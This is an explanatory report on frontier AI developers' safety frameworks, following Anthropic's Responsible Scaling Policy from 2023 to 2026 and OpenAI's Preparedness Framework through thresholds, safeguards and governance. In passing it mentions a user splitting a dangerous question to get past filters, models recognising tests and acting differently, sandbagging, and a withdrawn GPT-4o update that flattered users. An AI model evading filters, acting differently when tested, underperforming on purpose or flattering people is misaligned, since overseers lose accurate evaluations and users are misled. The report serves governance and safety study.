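# What frontier AI developers have learned about assessing, reducing and governing risk

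## The parts of a frontier AI risk process

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, at least twelve companies have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

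"Severe" mostly means harm on a mass scale, such as when a model helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Other harms get less attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risk, gives unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples.

The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. If a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the company will put stronger protections in place before going further. Most of the framework's other parts are ways to find out whether the model has that ability and whether the protections are enough.

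### Where the process came from

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said the framework's most notable feature was perhaps its commitment to pause scaling, or delay the deployment of new models, whenever their abilities advanced beyond the company's safety procedures. (Deployment means putting a model into use, by customers or by the company's own staff.) According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic developed the framework with METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

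A week later METR set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). According to METR, a developer with a good policy states which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections it relies on, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can tell if it keeps its word. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who expect catastrophe, since development would halt once dangerous abilities appeared, and to people who find the worry premature, since it could continue until then.

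That bargain works only if the tests are accurate, and METR acknowledged that nobody could yet promise tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. METR also expected voluntary commitments to fall short, and saw them as a first step and as practice for later regulation. It foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it included an escape clause. In some scenarios, a company that had exhausted every other way to contain its rivals' risks might continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

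Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). They promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and to proceed with a model only if the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France.

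METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that only three of the sixteen had detailed policies at that point. By March 2025, a month after the French summit, METR counted twelve. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a November 2025 update to that January's edition, dates more than half of the twelve to 2025, so those must have come out in the first weeks of the year. The deadline looks like a good example of a forcing function, a public goal or requirement that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise postpone.

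### Following one model through

The example here is a hypothetical model, Heron, which its developer expects to be much more capable than anything it has sold before. The risk process starts before Heron exists, when the developer chooses threat models. A threat model is a specific account of how a model could lead to serious harm, naming the actor, the route and the damage. In one of the developer's threat models, four people with undergraduate science degrees, some money and a year to spare use Heron to obtain and release a known pathogen, and thousands die. With this much detail, testers can see that they need to check whether Heron can help with months of troubleshooting, which a quiz on textbook biology would miss. "Terrorists might use AI" would be too vague to guide them. The developer would certainly also write threat models for cyberattacks and for AI that automates AI research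 and so speeds up the development of its successors, but this example follows only the biological one.

The next step is testing. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would raise a serious risk. Testers start with the cheaper evaluations, first biology questions that a computer can mark and then long answers that experts grade. The expensive evaluation is an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with Heron's help and some with only the internet. If a test has Heron run code or use tools, the testers put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for testing or training a model.

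Testers also have to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. A refusal doesn't show that Heron is unable to do a task if an attacker could get around the refusal, so the testers include a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Even then, finding nothing dangerous is weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teams, which look for flaws in a system, often miss them when they have limited time or access. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently.

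The developer now compares the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Heron's developer borrows the wording. How much a model helps depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because a company that compared each model only with the one before could take many small steps without ever crossing the threshold.

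What counts as "significantly" is still a matter of judgement. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while the science is young, while xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely on benchmark scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the thresholds across companies as ad hoc, with limited justification. Heron scores close to the experts, and the novices who used it did better than the others, but the trial was small. The testers can neither confirm nor rule out that Heron has crossed the threshold, so the company acts as if it had. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported doing this with new models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

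A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as a filter, an access limit, a security control or a monitoring system. Heron needs two kinds. The first kind stops people from misusing the model through the developer's own service. It includes training the model to refuse, vetting users, and running a classifier, which is a separate model that reads inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks dangerous ones. The second kind protects the weights, the numbers that encode a trained model's abilities, because a thief who copies them can run Heron on private machines with no classifier.

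Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. Some invented figures show why it is hard to estimate. Suppose the classifier misses 5 in 100 dangerous requests, and a second monitor, tested alone, misses 20 in 100. If the two fail independently, 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so 1 request in 100 gets past both. If every disguise that gets a request past the classifier also gets it past the monitor, the figure is 5 in 100. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is a good reason to close an account after a few flagged requests, although a single answer is not nearly enough to make a weapon.

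The company may gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It may also cite marginal risk, which is the risk its models add given the models others already offer. If a rival sells a model nearly as capable as Heron with weaker protections, Heron's marginal risk could be tiny even though its residual risk is substantial. The argument is sometimes fair, but it has the same moving baseline problem, because if every company measures itself against its competitors, the total risk can rise without any one company adding much.

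METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) says in a footnote that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be. AI developers typically lack the explicit numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

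Training a model and releasing it are separate decisions, and METR's 2023 proposal ties each to a different protection. Under the proposal, a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with similarly dangerous abilities until its security improves. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". At "High", safeguards against misuse must be ready before release. At "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Heron's developer judges the model to be at "High" and releases it to vetted customers first, then to everyone.

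When the company releases Heron, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests and safeguards. A few months later it also covers Heron in a risk report, a periodic document that combines threat models, capabilities and safeguards into an overall judgement of the company's risk. The company may invite an external review, in which an outside body sees non-public material and publishes its own judgement. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of this reporting.

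Meanwhile, the company watches how people use Heron. In the second month, its monitors find a user who has split a dangerous question into a dozen innocent-looking ones, a known way to get around filters. The company closes the account, retrains the classifier and writes a post-mortem describing the failure, its causes and the changes made afterwards. Then it revises the framework, because none of its tests had covered questions split up this way. Such revisions are routine, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

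### Who decides

In Heron's company, the testing team measures what the model can do, and a different team builds the safeguards. A responsible officer, who runs neither team, checks that both followed the policy and writes a recommendation for the chief executive, who makes the decision. The board receives the same recommendation so it can see when the chief executive departs from it. Employees can report a breach without going through their manager.

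The separation is there because the people who built Heron and the people with sales targets all want it released. A tester who reports to the head of the product has an incentive to find nothing wrong with it. Real arrangements vary. At the chip maker NVIDIA, a business unit leader must approve models with the second-highest risk score, and an independent committee must approve those with the highest. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Anthropic publishes a policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting those who report it.

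A company can have all of these parts without settling who has the final say in a disagreement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, recommended in July that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it remained unclear which body, if any, could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its graders relied on public documents and company surveys. Public documents are still a fair test on this point, because outsiders should be able to learn who can block a deployment.

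### What the published policies contain

METR has compared the frameworks three times, looking for the same nine elements. The December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the same twelve companies as the March edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
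|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and revision. Fewer make promises that could stop their next model, or that specify how hard testers must try to bring out a model's capabilities. Five of the twelve had not said they intended to test in a way that avoids underestimating the model, and thresholds are of little use if the tests can miss a model that has crossed them.

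The table records whether an element is present, so a vague sentence counts as much as a detailed procedure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the contents of the same number of frameworks. This report covers those results later, in the discussion of older risk management.

The row on halting development is probably the most out of date. METR counted eight companies as having conditions for a halt. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, four of those eight (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. METR had anticipated this competitive pressure in its 2023 escape clause.

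"At least twelve" is still the safest figure for the number of frameworks. The institute's index gives no new total. The institute found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and told the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the original sixteen companies in Seoul, so both were well over a year late. The total also depends on what counts as a framework. METR, for example, left out documents from IBM and Samsung that responded to the same commitments.

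### Lessons and best practices

Companies' accounts of what this process has taught them often mix lessons with best practices. A lesson is what an organisation concludes from its own experience, while a best practice is what it recommends to others. Heron's developer is reporting a lesson when it writes "our classifier missed questions that a user had split up". "Every developer should monitor whole accounts" is a best practice, and it needs much more support.

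To support the lesson, the company has to show what it expected, what happened and what it changed. Preferably, it should include dates and let an outsider see the internal record. It should also show that the change helped, since a plausible diagnosis can be wrong. One company's record is not enough to support the best practice. Other developers, with other models and customers, would need to have tried account monitoring and caught things they would otherwise have missed, with a burden they could manage.

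Published documents rarely distinguish current practice from practice shown to be best. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) offers guidelines for the industry's most delicate training runs and states that "these best practices reflect our current learnings". The Seoul signatories promised in 2024 to implement "current best practices", when three of them had detailed frameworks and the oldest framework was eight months old. Other organizations use more cautious terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several developers support, includes briefs on "emerging" practices in its *Publications*, and METR labels its sample frameworks "illustrative only". The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to the right kind of evidence because it combines developers' documented practices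 with peer-reviewed research.

There is little evidence about the results of these processes. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on how they manage AI risk. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls affected real-world outcomes.

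## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy is the oldest frontier safety framework, so it has the longest record of what happens when a company tries to follow one. Most of that record comes from Anthropic and its employees, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

### Safeguards or a pause

The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2 and intended for more capable models. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put the matching safeguards in place, or stop if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

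Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined, because it didn't know what safeguards would suit models several generations away. That was reasonable in 2023, when Claude was little more than a chatbot, but it meant the company had promised to meet requirements without knowing whether it could.

Anthropic has since said it hoped the policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and to build them sooner. It also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, it could take the evidence to governments and other developers and ask them to act too. Anthropic thought some later safeguards, such as defences against misuse by hostile states, would probably be too hard for one company. It left the policy's upper levels blank in the hope that, by the time these were needed,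 governments would see the danger and help.

### The first year's shortfalls

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, although one reading of an ambiguous passage required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the testers hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the policy's safety buffer, a sixfold margin of scaling before a model reaches the threshold.

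The missing elicitation is more serious than the three days, which hardly matter. Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, but it was judging its own lapses.

Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Version 2.0 doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Version 2.0 also replaced the sixfold buffer with a looser requirement, because the science of evaluation couldn't support such a precise number. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had missed both requirements before it relaxed them.

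Other changes in version 2.0 made the policy stricter, at least as written. Anthropic had previously used tests fixed in advance to judge whether a model was near a threshold. Version 2.0 required it to make a positive case that the model was well short of the threshold, so a gap in the tests no longer counted in the model's favour.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, built on AI Safety Levels |
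| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold for help to state programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of insiders whom ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
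| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets Anthropic's trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; changes who sees unredacted risk reports |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### The company's verdict on its own policy

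When Anthropic published version 3.0, it also explained which of its original hopes for the policy had come true. ASL-3 was the clearest success. Because of the policy, the company built classifiers, described in a later section, that block dangerous chemical and biological content to meet that standard. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 and says the burden on its operations was reasonable.

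Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing other developers and governments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers to publish one. The timing fits Anthropic's account, but METR was promoting the same idea and the Seoul summit gave sixteen companies a deadline for publishing their frameworks, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's policy contributed.

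Anthropic had expected to be able to tell clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

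This uncertainty was manageable within Anthropic, which could add the safeguards as a precaution, but it was a serious problem outside the company. A careful developer may spend money on classifiers because it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, but that is a weak argument for asking rivals to slow down or a government to make them.

Governments didn't supply the missing pressure. Anthropic says policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety made little progress at the federal level in the United States. Meanwhile, models were approaching the upper safety levels. Anthropic cites a report on protecting model weights by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers, and RAND describes it as "currently not possible".

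Anthropic restructured the policy instead of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It says easy definitions would have undermined the policy's intent.

### Karnofsky's account from inside

Holden Karnofsky, who led the redesign, has given a more personal explanation, speaking for himself and not for the company. He worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the next month. He helped promote the design he now criticises and helped write its replacement, so he knows the subject well but has a reason to favour the new version.

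Karnofsky's main conclusion is that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His example of a goal that worked is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Engineers had to build classifiers into the live product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Many of these people were busy with other priorities. The work got done because the policy made the goal official and a senior officer kept pressing for it. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection otherwise, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

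Security went less well, partly because employees disagreed about the target. Some thought ASL-3 required stopping even a skilled employee with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met it without its most prominent new control, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He also worries that the focus on weights distracted from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

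ASL-4 didn't motivate staff. They generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet that standard in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or imposing security so strict that it amounted to a pause. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope ASL-4 wouldn't be needed until later.

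The unreachable goal also put pressure on the risk assessment. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop developing and deploying models, at great cost to the business. The company therefore had a strong incentive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

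This is probably the most useful lesson in his account, because it applies to any company that runs a test and suffers the consequences of failing it. Making those consequences less severe would relieve the pressure, and so would having someone else run the test. Version 3 mostly does the first, although its provisions for external review are a step towards the second.

### What version 3 promises

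Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ greatly. For example, when AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep centralised logs of all critical development work, use AI tools to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematically test its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend).

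Anthropic recommends that each developer in the industry make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use the developer's products, or stolen weights, to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The argument must also cover insiders, including the chief executive. This would probably require security around RAND's SL4. RAND considers the next level up impossible today. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

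Some conditional promises remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures or delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Companies can rarely see what their rivals are training, so the promises may never take effect.

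The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, now fills the everyday role of the old commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, but says it will try not to make them easier simply because it is failing to meet them. Separate risk reports, covered in a later section, describe how much danger remains.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy and approves risk reports together with the chief executive. The two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the trust must give their own approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. This requirement is sensible because the argument that rivals are just as dangerous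 is easy to abuse.

Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one of the executives who receive reports must not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer can go to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

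The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto under this rule. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

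### A commitment that changes when it starts to bind

One objection is that a commitment matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic changed this one as the sacrifice became clear.

The objection has some support even from before version 3, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic also activated ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders the standard had left out of its scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument may well be right.

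Karnofsky expected the rewrite to upset people who wanted hard commitments. He says they worry that AI companies will do the wrong thing at important moments and that a vaguer policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning. One critic who responded to his account had expected Anthropic to break and weaken its commitments, and was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility on government regulation.

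Karnofsky replies that the promise was never absolute. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that the company let people get a stronger impression. He also argues that a lone pause could backfire while the evidence is ambiguous, because the public would see it as a false alarm and competitors as an opportunity. He thinks it was better to say this early than to wait until the commitment was about to constrain the company and then invoke an escape clause.

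That is a good defence of the new policy, but in making it Karnofsky concedes much of the objection to the old one. He doesn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, people who trusted Anthropic because of its promise to pause were relying on something that probably wouldn't have happened.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, cautiously sides with Anthropic. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It praises the Roadmap and the risk reports for their transparency, but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. It warns mainly that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July 2026, as the previous section described, four companies including Anthropic had weakened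 or dropped pledges to pause. That is consistent with the warning, but doesn't show that the other three were following Anthropic.

Evidence can partly settle whether the Roadmap can replace the threat of a pause, but there is only a little so far. By April 2026 Anthropic had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Those were modest goals, since starting a project is much easier than making it succeed. The company replaced the goal of launching the security projects with more detailed goals.

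A harder goal was for Anthropic to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. This is what Karnofsky's theory predicts, although Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

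### Doubling the pace of AI progress

The new policy was harder to apply to AI research. If AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, all the other dangers could arrive sooner, and safeguards might not keep up. Anthropic added a threshold for this capability in 2024 and has struggled to define it since.

Under version 3.4, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

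Progress has "doubled" when one year brings the gains that would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together increase "effective" scale 9-fold (3 × 3). Two normal years increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when the company gets an 81-fold increase in one year.

This is much harder than doubling the output of researchers. If chips and data centres arrive at the usual rate, computing power still triples, and better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3 = 27).

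Anthropic's figures show that productivity can rise much more than the pace of AI progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but the company's August 2026 risk report estimated that AI progress had sped up less than twofold.

The wording has changed repeatedly:

- In March 2025, version 2.1 set one threshold at fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one at dramatically speeding up progress. By February 2026, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the lower one, but that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it would like.
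- Version 3.0 asked whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer to progress itself or to the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 made clear that it meant progress.
- Version 3.4 dealt with a subtler case. Suppose that progress would have fallen to half its normal pace without AI, and that AI research tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but nothing is accelerating. Anthropic decided that this shouldn't count.

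To exclude that case, version 3.4 requires progress to be twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has seen without such help, sustained over at least three generations of models. The change has a reasonable purpose, since the threshold is meant to detect a feedback loop. But it also means that AI could be doing most of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as something else was slowing progress.

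Even with a precise definition, a small measurement error could change whether the requirement is met. METR, whose review a later section covers, calculated that the unpublished figures behind the August risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that means about a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with the required 81-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress that precisely.

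### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic announced in the filing for its initial public offering that it had reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

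The day before, the company had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible because evidence of faster progress arrives only after the research that caused it.

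But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim that softer consequences make honesty easier. Karnofsky says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown once the higher AI research threshold was crossed. Version 3.4 instead called for the security, monitoring and alignment work in the company's plan, and for external review of its risk reports. Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was clear that any current model met it, and when the company was about to sell shares. A sceptic could say the declaration was easy to make because it had so few consequences.

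It is also unclear whether the declaration brings Anthropic closer to triggering its conditional promise to delay. That promise applies when the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. But the threshold is a rate of progress, which describes a company rather than any one model. Anthropic has said that it met the threshold and that its newest released model didn't, so the policy doesn't settle which model, if any, would count as highly capable.

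### The delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down. But he called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

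Anthropic delayed training its latest model to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. It had decided that the next generation required a higher standard than it had reached. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, and he would extend it if safety progress fell short by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

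Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, described a new rule that requires the company to wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. The rule directly addresses the feedback loop behind the AI research threshold, although two weeks is a short interruption.

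Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It was more than some people expected. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the stock market filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

Others doubted that the pause was a real sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that moving researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice, and a third said that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An outsider can't settle this without seeing the original training schedule and how the company used its computers during the pause.

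The delay doesn't show that the policy slows Anthropic down, either. Nothing in version 3.4 clearly required the delay, and Amodei mentioned neither the policy nor the threshold in the paragraph announcing it. Version 3.1 had stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the delay was an example of this. Anthropic also decides what counts as enough progress to start training in January, and Amodei gave no measurable standard for that decision in his announcement.

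## OpenAI's release decisions and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Anthropic rewrote its policy before the strictest requirements took effect, but OpenAI's published framework didn't yet specify safeguards for its top level when the company found, in August 2026, that a new model, Astra, might have reached it. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered people, a failure the framework wasn't designed to catch. Most of what is known about both cases comes from OpenAI, though outside testers also examined Astra.

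### How OpenAI approves a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk from it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the ability to severe harm, and a threat model in which the harm is that severe. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The risk must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the same harm with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

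That last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and could still be remedied, such as people relying too much on a chatbot.

Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also studies five "research categories" but does not test every major release for them. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

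Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing danger, while one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
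| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

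A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs strong security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself before deploying it widely inside the company. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. If a model is rated Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

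A company could double its pace of progress, as Anthropic's threshold requires, and still be a long way from OpenAI's fivefold figure.

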